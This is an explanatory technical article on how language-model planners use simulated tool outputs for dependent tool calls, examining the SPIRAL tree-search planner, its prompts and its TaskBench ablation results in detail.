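# Simulated tool outputs in multi-step planning by language models

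## Dependent tool calls and the values a planner does not yet have

Simulated tool outputs are a language model's predictions of what an outside program would return, written before the program runs. A model can use them to continue planning when a later step depends on a value that an earlier step has not yet produced. Alternatively, it can stop to run the earlier step, or leave a placeholder to fill in later.

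On its own, a language model produces only text. To search the web, read a calendar or convert a file, it needs a *tool*, an outside program or service that an application makes available to it. A *tool call* is the model's request to run a tool, consisting of the tool's name and its arguments, the values the tool should work on. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application reads the request, runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which then continues.

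A tool's *real output* is what it returns when it runs. An *observation* is the text that enters the model's context (everything the model has as input when it writes) as the result of a call. The observation is usually the real output, but sometimes a model has written it in the tool's place. An *agent* is a system that calls tools to finish a task, and its *planner* is the model, or a role that a model is prompted to play, that proposes the next call.

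### A pipeline of four calls

A small example comes from Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, which presents a planner that uses simulated outputs to search among possible plans. A user has a text file, example.txt, and wants an agent to turn it into speech, enhance the audio, transcribe the result and translate the transcript into French. Four tools do the work:

| Call | Tool | What it needs | What it returns |
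|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text-to-Speech | example.txt | the name of a new audio file |
| 2 | Audio-to-Audio | the name of that file | the name of an enhanced file |
| 3 | Automatic Speech Recognition | the name of the enhanced file | a transcript |
| 4 | Translation | the transcript | French text |

The user has named example.txt, so the planner can write the first call immediately. The second call needs the name of an audio file that won't exist until Text-to-Speech has run. The tool might name the file output.wav, speech_0413.wav, or a string of random characters in a temporary folder, and the request doesn't specify which. When Zhang and colleagues removed the output-predicting component from their planner, it failed on this task. They attributed the failure to the missing filename, which left the enhancement step without a valid input.

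The second call is a *dependent call*, meaning that one of its arguments comes from an earlier call's output. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) write such an argument as a function φ(x, o₁, …, oₘ), where x is the user's request and the o's are the outputs of the calls it depends on. They also draw a task as a graph, with a point for each call and an arrow from each call to any call that uses its output. Two calls can run at the same time if no chain of arrows connects them. The graph of the audio pipeline is a single line of four points, so each tool must wait for the one before it.

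Dependence makes a task harder even when the number of functions stays the same. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) built tasks around ten core functions and varied how deeply they depended on one another. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the tasks at depth 1 and under 30% at depths between 4 and 8. Some models recovered slightly when the ten functions formed a single unbranched chain, which suggests that side branches account for part of the difficulty. The audio pipeline has no side branches, and its difficulty comes only from the missing values.

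### Waiting, leaving a placeholder, or predicting

The simplest remedy is to run Text-to-Speech and read its output before writing the next call. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this pattern its usual name. The model writes a short piece of reasoning and then a call, the application runs the call and returns the real output, and the model reasons again with that output in its context. A ReAct agent can therefore copy the real filename from its context when it writes the enhancement call.

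In the ReAct experiments, real tool outputs also kept the model from inventing facts, but they did not improve its reasoning. The experiments compared ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without tools and has to supply from memory whatever a search would have found. In a hand-labelled sample of right and wrong answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated itself, and 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. ReAct's overall HotpotQA score was slightly lower, at 27.4% compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting.

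Three studies suggest that agents usually spend more time running the language model than waiting for tools. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that tools took 16 to 37% of total running time on three sets of tasks, and the 16% came from a benchmark with an artificial delay of two seconds. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) gives 13 to 48%. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model took 71 to 98% of the time, leaving at most 29% for tools. These figures weaken the case for using prediction to save time, since the model has to write the prediction too. The case is stronger for the rare slow call. In the web-browsing tasks that Bai and colleagues timed, half the tool calls finished within 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took about 70 seconds or longer. Running calls in parallel would save little time, because only 15 to 25%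 of calls in two common agent benchmarks could run alongside the call before.

The expense comes from sending the same text repeatedly. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) describes how an agent sends the accumulated history of earlier calls and reasoning each time it returns to the model, so the context grows with every round. The audio pipeline takes five requests, one for each call and one for the final answer. If the first request is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and each round adds 500, the five requests total 15,000 tokens of input. Serving systems can avoid some of the repeated work by storing text that the model has already processed, but the history still grows.

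Some tool calls cannot be undone. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort tools into four kinds: pure tools, which only compute from their arguments; reads, which look at stored data without changing it; writes, which make changes that a later call can correct; and destructive tools, which delete data, reach other people or move money. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has labels for similar distinctions, and by default an application should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. Text-to-Speech only adds a file, so an agent loses little by trying it. But if an agent buys a non-refundable flight and then finds the hotel full, it cannot get the money back, even though every tool output it received was real.

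A planner can avoid the rounds of waiting by writing the second call with a *placeholder*, a symbol such as #E1 that stands for the first call's output. The program that runs the plan fills in the real value when it arrives. *NESTFUL* (2024), a benchmark of more than 1,800 tasks with nested calls, labels each call so that a later one can use `$var_1.result$` as an argument. Kovalenko and Redchych use a similar reference, which can only pick out one field of an earlier result; they mention LLMCompiler as a system in which the model writes the whole graph of calls for another program to run. With placeholders, one request to the model can produce the entire audio pipeline. The tools take just as long to run, but the model accounts for less of the time and cost, and the plan contains no invented filenames. However, the planner must choose all four calls before it sees any result. If Text-to-Speech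 splits a long text into two audio files, the plan has no step for the second. If the plan includes a payment, the payment goes out when its turn comes, whatever the earlier calls returned.

The planner's remaining option is to use a *simulated output*. A *simulator*, which may be the same language model under a different prompt, predicts that Text-to-Speech would return output.wav, and the planner writes the enhancement call with output.wav as its argument. No tool has run, so the planner can draft several plans and discard most of them without having to undo anything. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use simulation for this reason in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, since an agent that explores websites by clicking cannot always reverse actions such as placing an order. Their system, WebDreamer, has a model describe the likely result of each candidate action, then carries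 out the most promising one.

On three test websites, an agent that acted without simulating or exploring first took 68 to 88 seconds per task, WebDreamer took 179 to 234, and an agent that explored by real clicks took 749 to 972. The exploring agent could go back only because the test sites allowed a reset, after which it repeated its earlier clicks. Success rates rose in the same order, from 17.6% to 23.6% to 26.2%. Simulation therefore took longer than acting directly, but it brought more than half of the improvement from real exploration in less than a third of the time.

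Unlike the other two choices, predicting the missing value carries the risk that the prediction is false and the plan looks better than it is. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), agents planned moves for the board game Diplomacy in a simulation run by a language model, and the real game engine then replayed the plans. When the model did not have the other players' moves, the plans looked more successful in the simulation than they proved to be in the engine.

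### Handles, content and conditions

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the next step uses it. The audio filename is a *handle*, a value the planner passes on without reading, so any name works if it leads to the right file. If the simulator writes output.wav and the real name is speech_0413.wav, the enhancement call stops with a missing-file error. Substituting the real name wherever the false one occurs fixes this, and the four calls stay in their order. But if the folder already holds an output.wav from last week, the call processes the wrong recording without an error. Similarly, if a predicted order number matches another real order, a cancellation tool cancels the wrong order.

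The transcript is *content*, because the fourth call works on its text. If the planner simulates the transcript, the result is a fluent French translation of words that are not in the recording. The translation tool raises no error, since any English text is valid input, and fixing the mistake requires rerunning every step that used the false text. A planner that had read example.txt could guess this transcript fairly well, because the recording is that text read aloud, but the request gives only the file's name.

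A *condition* is an output that the planner tests to choose its next step. The audio pipeline has none, but Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a task in which the right action depends on the weather. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a table outdoors if the forecast is dry and cinema tickets if it is not. One wrong word in the simulated forecast puts the wrong booking in the plan. Inserting the real forecast afterwards does not fix the plan, because the planner never wrote the other booking. The planner has to discard the steps it built on the prediction, a procedure called *rollback*, and plan again from the test onwards. If the agent has already paid for the table, rollback comes too late. A simulator can also easily get a condition right by luck. This one has only two possible answers, so a simulator with no information about the weather can seem competent for quite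 a while.

A placeholder can stand in for a filename or for a transcript being passed to a translation tool, but not for a weather forecast when the planner's next step depends on whether it will rain.

### Language models as world models

A *world model* is any model that predicts an environment's next state from its present state and an action. The idea comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program that learns from rewards also learns how its environment behaves, so that it can try out actions in advance. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces that line of work through Sutton (1991) and Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), and includes programming interfaces and file systems among the environments a world model can cover.

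Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) brought language models into this history with *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. Their method, RAP, used a language model as its own world model, prompting it to propose an action and then to predict the resulting state. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks, the action might be to pick up the orange block, and the model would predict the new arrangement. RAP solved 64% of problems that needed two, four or six moves, while chain-of-thought prompting solved almost none. The predicted states do not account for all of this difference, because RAP also searched among alternative sequences of moves. Blocksworld states are also easy to predict because the prompt gave the rules that determine each new arrangement, whereas a planner has no such rule for predicting the name that a speech service will give to a file.

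Zhang and colleagues apply the scheme to tools. Their state s is the history of calls and observations so far:

sₜ = (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each a is a call, with its tool name and arguments, and each o is an output. They use the plain letter for predicted outputs as well. A hat keeps the two apart, so that o is a real output and ô a simulated one. Running the call aₜ produces oₜ₊₁. A simulator W produces ôₜ₊₁ instead, from the history and the call:

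ôₜ₊₁ ~ W( · | sₜ, aₜ)

The next state is the old one with the call and its observation added at the end: sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ₊₁) for a real observation, or sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ⊕ (aₜ, ôₜ₊₁) for a simulated one. In the audio pipeline, a₀ is the Text-to-Speech call, o₁ is the name the tool actually gives its file, and ô₁ might be output.wav. The enhancement call, a₁, takes its filename from whichever of the two is in s₁.

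## How a model simulates an output and passes it to the next call

In SPIRAL, a planner that Zhang and colleagues built at IBM, a single language model fills three roles, each with its own prompt. As planner, it proposes a tool call. As simulator, it predicts what the call would return. As critic, it reads the plan so far and scores it between 0 and 1. An ordinary program runs the search by choosing which unfinished plan to extend, sending the model each prompt in turn and keeping the scores. No tool runs at any point. Zhang and colleagues call the simulator a learned world model, but they did not train it to simulate tools, so its predictions rely on the model's general training.

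### Searching a tree of plans

Even a short task can have many possible plans. One of the tool collections in SPIRAL's tests has 19 machine-learning tools, so there are 19⁴, or 130,321, possible sequences of four tool calls, even before the planner chooses their arguments. These possibilities form a tree. Its root is the user's request, with no calls made yet. Each branch is a possible next call and leads to a *node*, a state made up of the calls so far and their outputs.

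*Monte Carlo tree search* grows such a tree one node at a time and mostly explores branches where earlier attempts have scored well. It is best known from programs that play board games such as Go. For each node, the program keeps a total reward v and a visit count c, the number of rewards in that total. Each iteration of the search has four steps. In *selection*, the program moves from parent to child, starting at the root, until it reaches a *leaf*, a node with no children. In *expansion*, it adds a child to the leaf. In *simulation*, a game-playing program typically makes random moves from the new position until the game ends, to estimate roughly who is winning. (The name Monte Carlo refers to this random sampling.) In *backpropagation*, the program adds the result to v, and 1 to c, for every node on the path back to the root.

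Selection is the delicate step. The program should return to calls that have scored well, but it should also give a fair trial to calls it has hardly looked at. The usual rule, Upper Confidence Bound for Trees or UCT, gives each child i of a parent p the score

UCTᵢ = vᵢ / cᵢ + C √(ln cₚ / cᵢ)

and the program moves to the child with the highest score. The fraction vᵢ / cᵢ is the child's average reward. The other term is a bonus for neglect: it shrinks as the child's own visits increase, and grows slowly while the visits go to its siblings. The constant C sets the size of the bonus, and Zhang and colleagues use 1.5.

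Suppose the search for the audio pipeline has reached the state after Text-to-Speech, and the tree holds two possible next calls. One enhances the audio, and has averaged 0.9 over six visits. The other skips enhancement and goes straight to speech recognition, and has averaged 0.7 over three. The parent has ten visits, nine through its children and one from when the program created it. The scores are:

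- enhance: 0.9 + 1.5 √(ln 10 / 6) ≈ 1.83
- recognise speech: 0.7 + 1.5 √(ln 10 / 3) ≈ 2.01

The program therefore explores the call with the lower average. If two more visits leave that average unchanged, the scores become 1.87 and 1.76, and the search returns to enhancement.

### One iteration with a simulated output

A game-playing program can play random moves to the end of a game because the rules determine what each move does. Tools have no such rules, and random calls with random arguments would seldom form a plan. SPIRAL replaces the random moves with a single predicted step. The planner proposes one call, the simulator writes an output for it, the program adds both to the history, and the critic scores the result.

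Scoring every step also gets round a problem of timing. When Zhang and colleagues set the task out formally, the reward is zero until the plan is finished, so a half-built plan would give the search nothing to go on. They therefore give each new node a reward immediately:

R = α R_base + (1 − α) ρ

Here ρ is the critic's score, R_base is a heuristic check on whether the call is valid, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each. The paper gives no formula for R_base. In the experiments α is 0.5, so ρ and R_base count equally.

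At the start of the audio task the tree is only a root, and selection ends where it began. The planner proposes running Text-to-Speech on example.txt, and the simulator predicts output.wav. If the call is valid, with R_base = 1, and the critic gives it ρ = 0.8, the reward is

R = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

The program records v = 0.9 and c = 1 for the new node and for the root. In the next iteration it moves down to the Text-to-Speech node, where the planner proposes enhancing output.wav. Say the critic scores this step higher, at 0.9, for a reward of 0.95. Backpropagation then raises the Text-to-Speech node to v = 1.85 and c = 2, an average of 0.925. The average rises because the call led to a promising next step, although the call itself is unchanged. If R_base is 1 for any valid call, every valid call earns at least 0.5, however low the critic's score.

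The search has a budget of 50 iterations. Each iteration that adds a node takes three requests to the model, so a full search can use up to 150 requests before any tool has run. A ReAct agent would need five requests to finish the audio pipeline with real outputs. SPIRAL's requests are short, but they must run one after another, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes longer than writing a plan in one pass. When the budget runs out, the program returns the path with the best record of rewards and visits, as a list of calls with the simulated values already written into their arguments.

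The published pseudocode cannot exactly match the working program. It gives a leaf one child, after which the node is no longer a leaf, and it has no step for adding a second. Run as written, it would build a tree with a single branch, and UCT would have nothing to choose between. The paper's diagram shows two alternatives from one state, so the working program presumably expands some nodes more than once. Even so, the alternatives may be rather similar, because the planner runs at a *temperature* of 0.1. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at that level the model will usually repeat the same proposal.

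### The prompts and the values they pass along

Zhang and colleagues print the prompts in full, and the way a value gets from one call to the next depends on their wording.

The planner's prompt contains the plan so far and descriptions of the tools. The model must answer with a single line of code, either the next call or a `finish` call that ends the plan. If an earlier step produced a line of the form `tool_output = <value>`, the planner "MUST use that exact" value in the arguments of the next tool.

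The simulator's prompt describes the model as "a simulated API tool" (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). The model must answer in one line, starting with `Observation: tool_output = ` followed by "a plausible result". For a tool that creates a file, the result should be a new filename, such as edited_image.png. For a tool that analyses something, it should be a short description, and the prompt gives a red sports car as an example. The observation must also be grounded in the user's request.

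Both prompts use the words `tool_output`. The simulator uses them to mark its value, so the program can find it without interpreting free text, and the planner has an instruction to copy that value into the next call. Without this instruction, the planner might make up a plausible file name for the enhancement call, such as speech.wav, and the simulated chain would break because the name wouldn't match the simulator's output.

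Here is the audio pipeline under both rules. The name output.wav is an example from Zhang and colleagues, and the other outputs illustrate what the prompt would allow.

| Call, with the value the planner has copied | Instruction the simulator follows | Simulated output |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-Speech on example.txt | new filename | output.wav |
| Audio-to-Audio on output.wav | new filename | enhanced_output.wav |
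| Automatic Speech Recognition on enhanced_output.wav | short description | a talk about the user's project |
| Translation of "a talk about the user's project" | short description | un exposé sur le projet de l'utilisateur |

The simulated filenames work well enough, because they only have to identify the file that the next call takes from the previous one. The transcript has to supply actual content, and the same rules produce a short description instead. That would be a reasonable output for a tool that labels pictures, but speech recognition returns the spoken words. Under the copying rule, the planner must then pass the description to the translation tool as if it were the speech. The four tools are still in the right order, but the text in the last call is useless.

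The copying rule also assumes that each call uses the output of the one before it, which is true of the audio pipeline. But if a user asks for a film and then a taxi, the taxi booking doesn't need the film player's output, so the planner has to break the rule as written to produce a sensible call.

A `finish` call must include the final answer, even though no tool has run yet. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the colour of the car in example.jpg. SPIRAL's plan has a call to an object detector, then a `finish` call with the answer that the car is red. Zhang and colleagues count this plan as a success. No tool had examined the picture, so the colour came from the model, which may have picked it up from the red sports car in the simulator's prompt.

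### What the simulator has to go on

By the paper's formal definition, the simulator works from the whole state and the call, and the pseudocode passes it both. The prompt template is narrower. It has a slot for the user's goal and a slot for the current call, and none for the history. With the goal g in place of the state sₜ, what the template describes is

ôₜ₊₁ ~ W( · | g, aₜ)

Earlier steps can influence the prediction only through values the planner copied into the call. The template also leaves out the tool descriptions, which the planner has. The model therefore predicts the output of Audio-to-Audio from the tool's name, the arguments and its general knowledge of what such a tool might do.

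The simulator also cannot access a file system, so it cannot check whether example.txt exists or whether the folder already contains an output.wav. The instruction to supply a *new* filename is hard to follow without a list of the old ones, and the simulator does not even have the names it made up earlier in the same plan. If a user wants a photograph cropped in two ways and the results compared, the simulator might name both edited_image.png, and the comparison tool would then receive the same name twice.

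The simulator and the critic run at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. Zhang and colleagues chose this to make the outputs reliable from one use to the next. Because the template is also narrow, the same call for the same user gets the same output wherever it appears in the plan. If a plan lists the files in a folder, deletes one, and lists them again, both listing calls give the simulator the same prompt, so the second list will still include the deleted file.

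SPIRAL's search tries different calls but simulates only one outcome for each and keeps it. This matters most when a plan depends on a condition such as the weather. If the simulator predicts a dry evening, every plan that follows from that forecast call will be for dry weather, and more iterations will not produce a plan for rain. A game-playing program that faces dice, by contrast, can sample many throws.

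The template also doesn't mention errors. It calls for a plausible result, and a model prompted to act as a working tool will usually produce a successful one. When the planner generated a call to play movie.mp4 instead of example.mp4, the file the user had named, the simulator predicted that the film would play, and the critic gave the plan a high score. A real player would probably have failed because the file was missing.

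These gaps also affect the critic. Zhang and colleagues describe it as judging the proposed action while the simulator predicts the output, but in the pseudocode it runs after the simulator and receives the new state, including the simulated output. Its prompt contains the user's request and the plan so far, with instructions to judge whether the plan is coherent, making progress and likely to succeed. The critic returns one line with a score and a brief justification. The simulator's output is labelled "Observation", the same word a ReAct agent would use for a real output, and the critic's prompt includes no warning that a model wrote it.

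So ρ measures how good the plan would be if the predictions were true. This is still useful, because a critic can detect that a plan translates a transcript before any step has produced one, whatever the files are called. If the plan predicts a dry forecast and then makes an outdoor booking, however, the critic has no way to tell that the forecast is wrong. The plan is coherent and deserves its high score on the evidence the critic has.

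The same model acts as planner, simulator and critic, and the simulator has less information than the planner. Its prediction therefore cannot add any fact about the user's files or the weather that the planner could not have guessed. The simulator writes the guess as a specific string in a specific place, so that the next call can be complete and the critic has something to assess. This may be enough when the simulated output is a filename.

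### Simulators built for training

Some simulators receive more context and can reject a call. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train agents by reinforcement learning. A small, freely available model generates the tasks, simulates the user and the tools, and grades the agent's work. Its prompt for simulating a tool includes the conversation so far, the tools' specifications and the user's goal.

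Before it writes any output, this simulator has to check that the call is in the proper format, names a tool that exists, and includes every required argument, with values of the right type that make sense in context. If the call fails a check, the simulator returns an error, such as a message that an email has no recipient. It would reject an Audio-to-Audio call that includes no file, but it could not detect that a file named in the call is missing from the user's disk, because that mistake does not appear in the text.

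The output of a valid call has to be consistent with earlier outputs. The conversation is the simulator's record of the state, so a simulator with this prompt at least has the information it needs to leave a deleted file out of the second listing. The record is only text, not a database. The training tasks were also short, with at most three tool turns.

Tang and colleagues also tell the simulator to avoid generic values. It should write something like ProjectReport_2024_Q1.pdf instead of file1.txt, and an identifier full of random letters and digits instead of 123. This seems right for training, since an agent can only get such a value by reading the output and copying it. It could be a disadvantage in a plan that is waiting for real tools, because anyone looking over the plan might recognise file1.txt as a stand-in, while the project report looks like a real document.

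They do not require the simulator's outputs to be correct. If a simulated weather tool reports light rain in Seattle, they argue, whether it is actually raining matters less than whether the agent chooses the right tool, gives it the right city and date, and bases its answer on the result. This argument holds for an agent in training, which will later get other forecasts from other tools, but a planner choosing between an outdoor table and cinema tickets needs the actual forecast.

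The training results indicate that an agent can learn from a simulator no more capable than itself. Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, trained in an environment simulated by another copy of itself, and its score on the multi-turn part of a standard tool-calling benchmark rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. With a simulator roughly fifty times as large, it reached only 41.3%, although Tang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they used a compressed version of the larger model. One reason an equally capable simulator can help is that its prompt includes information the agent lacks, namely what the user ultimately wants, which the user's opening message may only hint at. SPIRAL's simulator has no such advantage over its planner.

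Simulated outputs can also be part of written examples that smaller models learn from. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026), a model first writes a series of calls, with references in place of missing values. For instance, a call that books cinema tickets takes `$1.showtimes[0]`, the first showtime in the output of call 1. Another prompt then produces a user request that these calls would satisfy. After that, a model simulates the output of each call, and the results replace the references in the calls that depend on them.

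In one of their examples, a user wants some text on a business card. The simulated output of `create_card` contains a long identifier that begins card_9f4b2c6e, and the call that adds the text takes the same identifier as an argument. Here the reference already specifies which part of which output goes in the slot, so a program can copy the value without judgement. In SPIRAL, by contrast, the planner reads a value and writes it out again, and the only sign in the plan that two calls are connected is that the same string occurs in both.

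Crouse and colleagues keep no state behind their simulated tools, so they cannot tell when a tool would have failed. They add the errors afterwards. A model attempts a call, and if it differs from the correct version, a model writes a hint about the difference, which goes into the conversation as the tool's error message. In one case the agent logs a meal at zero calories and the tool returns an error message that the count should reflect actual intake, though a real calorie counter might well have accepted the zero.

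Neither of these simulators plans anything for a user. An invented card number does no harm in a training example because there is no real card it should match.

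## What simulated values added on the TaskBench benchmark

To find out how much SPIRAL depends on its simulator, Zhang and colleagues ran the system without it, otherwise unchanged. On tasks that use machine-learning tools, the success rate with one model fell from 97.44% to 69.48%. On everyday tasks such as booking hotels and paying bills, it fell from 98.35% to 92.89%. How strongly the first drop supports the use of simulated outputs depends on what the tasks were and what counted as success.

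### Tasks built backwards from their answers

Both sets of tasks come from *TaskBench*, a benchmark that Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) built from a graph of tools. An arrow from one tool to another means that the second can follow the first. For each task, they sampled a piece of the graph, either a single tool, a chain or a branching structure, with up to ten tools. GPT-4 then wrote a user request that those tools would satisfy and filled in the arguments. The sampled piece became the *reference*, the correct plan for that request.

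The arrows mean different things in the two sets. HuggingFace has 23 tools, each a type of machine-learning model, and an arrow joins two of them only if the output of the first is the right type of input for the second. For example, speech recognition can follow Text-to-Speech because it takes audio as input. DailyLifeAPIs has 40 services, and its arrows show only the order of the calls. It has 1,560 arrows (40 × 39), so any service can follow any other. Shen and colleagues wrote documentation for these services but never implemented them, so an agent can plan to call `book_hotel`, but there is no program to run.

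TaskBench therefore scores a plan by comparing its text with the reference. Its main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the plan's items that are in the reference) and recall R (the share of the reference's items that are in the plan):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a plan for the audio pipeline leaves out the enhancement step. All three of its tools are among the reference's four, so P is 1, R is 3/4 and the tool score is 0.86. The links between tools have a separate score. The plan has two links, and only the one from speech recognition to translation is among the reference's three, so the link score is 0.4.

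Another score covers the values of the arguments. In the reference, the second call takes the tag `<node-0>`, a placeholder for the output of the first call. A SPIRAL plan has output.wav there instead. If the scorer compared SPIRAL's four arguments directly with the reference, only example.txt would match, and a plan with the right tools in the right order would score 0.25 for its values.

### What counted as success

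SPIRAL's published scores are far too high to come from that measure, unless a script first turned the invented filenames back into tags. Zhang and colleagues report a single success rate, defined as the percentage of tasks "correctly solved". A language model probably judged this, since their appendix mentions a simpler prompt for the final evaluation but prints only the prompts for the planner, simulator and critic.

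The paper's examples don't follow one clear rule. The user who wanted to know the colour of the car in example.jpg had asked for the Visual Question Answering tool by name, but SPIRAL's plan used only the object detector. A plan from LATS, another tree-search planner, called the detector and then asked the Visual Question Answering tool the right question. The captions mark SPIRAL's plan as a success and the LATS plan as a failure. Zhang and colleagues explain that the user's choice of tool was misleading and that the detector was enough. TaskBench would presumably have used the named tool as its reference, because GPT-4 wrote each request from the sampled tools.

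In another example, the user wants to classify the table in an image and then detect the objects in the image. SPIRAL's plan only classifies the table, and this also counts as a success.

Other plans seem to have failed for stricter reasons. One request was for a hotel room, an online meeting, a credit card payment, a medical consultation and a library book. A version of SPIRAL without its planner prompt produced all five calls with the right details, but in a different order. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure to form a valid sequence, although none of the five tasks depends on another. Comparing the plan with a reference could produce that result, because links in DailyLifeAPIs represent only order.

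The scores are high enough overall to suggest that the judging was fairly lenient. Under Zhang and colleagues' success measure, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, scored 92% on the multi-step HuggingFace tasks with chain-of-thought prompting. When Shen and colleagues required a plan's whole graph to match the reference, GPT-4 succeeded on 96% of one-tool tasks but only 54% of four-tool tasks. Llama 3.3 is newer than GPT-4, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

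The references also contain mistakes. In a sample of 148 TaskBench items, Shen and colleagues found errors in 18. In one, the user asks the system to find articles about climate change, analyse their sentiment and translate the non-English ones. The reference passes the sentiment result to the translator, which would then translate a word like "negative" instead of the articles. Running the plan once would have exposed the problem. If about 12% of the items in SPIRAL's tests had similar faults, a system could reach 98% under strict matching only by reproducing most of those faults.

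No tool ran in SPIRAL's experiments. DailyLifeAPIs had no tools that could be run, and Zhang and colleagues list the use of live tool outputs as a future study. The README for their code describes TaskBench data files and a program for sending requests to language models, but no working tools. The default settings in the README also differ from the paper's. The exploration constant is 1.0 instead of 1.5, and the simulator temperature is 0.2 instead of 0. The README includes a warning that results may vary.

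### Results with and without the simulator

Each experiment had five runs with different random seeds. Each run used a new random sample of 121 tasks from DailyLifeAPIs or 500 from HuggingFace. The tests covered five open models from 2024 and 2025, all well behind current ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran an *ablation study* on two of the five, removing one part of the system at a time. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with chain-of-thought prompting for comparison.

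| Version | HuggingFace, Llama 3.3 | HuggingFace, Llama 4 | DailyLifeAPIs, Llama 3.3 | DailyLifeAPIs, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPIRAL | 97.44 | 93.04 | 98.35 | 83.30 |
| No simulator | 69.48 | 55.28 | 92.89 | 80.99 |
| No planner prompt | 87.48 | 91.08 | 94.71 | 81.82 |
| No critic | 90.08 | 75.16 | 87.27 | 80.00 |
| Same reward for every valid step | 89.12 | 74.44 | 88.27 | 79.01 |
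| Standard tree search, 50 iterations | 89.44 | 73.44 | 86.28 | 80.16 |
| Chain-of-thought, one pass | 92.48 | 76.43 | 94.87 | 57.95 |

On HuggingFace, removing the simulator reduced successes more than any other change. Llama 3.3 had 699 fewer successes in 2,500 attempts, and Llama 4 Maverick had 944 fewer. On DailyLifeAPIs, Llama 3.3 had 33 fewer successes in 605 attempts, and Llama 4 Maverick had 14 fewer.

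Those 14 may be due to chance, because the success rates behind them had a standard deviation of more than four percentage points across runs. Zhang and colleagues also report two scores for full SPIRAL with Llama 4 on DailyLifeAPIs, 83.6% and 80.8%, both from a test in which it retried the tasks that chain-of-thought prompting had failed. The difference between these scores is slightly bigger than the difference from removing the simulator.

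At least one other number is probably wrong. For Qwen 2.5 72B on HuggingFace, SPIRAL scored 97.73% on single-step tasks, 98.52% on multi-step tasks and 97.08% overall, but the overall rate should lie between the other two.

### Pipelines and errands

The contrast probably arises because HuggingFace tasks pass files from tool to tool, while many daily-life tasks are lists of separate errands. A planner needs a filename to write the second call of the audio pipeline, but it can write a call to pay an electricity bill without any output from a restaurant booking, and the user has usually supplied the date, name or amount.

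TaskBench's construction fits this explanation, because only the HuggingFace arrows require one tool's output to suit the next tool's input. The other ablations also fit, because no other part of SPIRAL was so important on one set and so unimportant on the other. Removing the critic, for example, lowered Llama 3.3's score by about 7 points on HuggingFace and 11 on DailyLifeAPIs.

A more direct test would separate tasks by the number of calls. A one-call task has no dependent call, so removing the simulator should not lower success on it. Zhang and colleagues make this split for full SPIRAL but not for the ablations, so the effect on multi-step tasks can only be estimated roughly. Llama 3.3's chain-of-thought scores imply that about a third of the HuggingFace tasks needed one call. If SPIRAL without its simulator still solved 99% of those, its success on multi-step tasks must have fallen from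 97% to about 55%.

TaskBench's third set, which covers multimedia tools, would have provided another test. These tools pass files to one another, as the HuggingFace models do, so removing the simulator should have caused a large drop there too. Zhang and colleagues left the set out because, they said, many multimedia tasks take a single step. But in Shen and colleagues' figures, multimedia tasks use 3.68 tools on average, slightly more than the 3.47 for HuggingFace tasks.

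DailyLifeAPIs also has some calls that depend on the output of earlier ones. In one request, the user wants the latest shopping deals found and then emailed to someone, and the email must include the text of the deals. These dependent calls may account for part of Llama 3.3's smaller drop.

### A broken pipeline or a worse plan

Even if file passing explains where the simulator mattered, the ablation doesn't show how much simulation helps. Removing the simulator takes away its predictions, but it also leaves the rest of the system without an input it was designed to have, so the planner has no earlier value to copy into the next call. Zhang and colleagues don't specify what, if anything, the planner received instead.

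Chain-of-thought prompting gives an idea of how well the same model plans without a simulator. The model writes the whole plan in one pass, so it can make up a filename for one call and use it again in the next. With Llama 3.3 on HuggingFace, this scored 92.48%, so the model could evidently plan these tasks without simulated outputs. Removing the simulator took SPIRAL from 5 points above that score to 23 points below it, a loss of 28 points.

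With Llama 3.3, every version of SPIRAL with a part missing scored below one-pass planning on both sets of tasks, as did the standard tree search. Search seems to have made this model's plans worse unless all of SPIRAL's parts were in place.

The results with Llama 4 support SPIRAL more strongly. On HuggingFace, the full system beat one-pass planning by nearly 17 points, and the version without a simulator scored 21 points below the full system. But the version with the simulator but no critic scored 75%, slightly worse than one-pass planning, so simulated outputs alone did not produce the gain. On DailyLifeAPIs, SPIRAL beat one-pass planning by 25 points, and 23 of those points remained without the simulator, so most of that improvement must have come from something else in the search.

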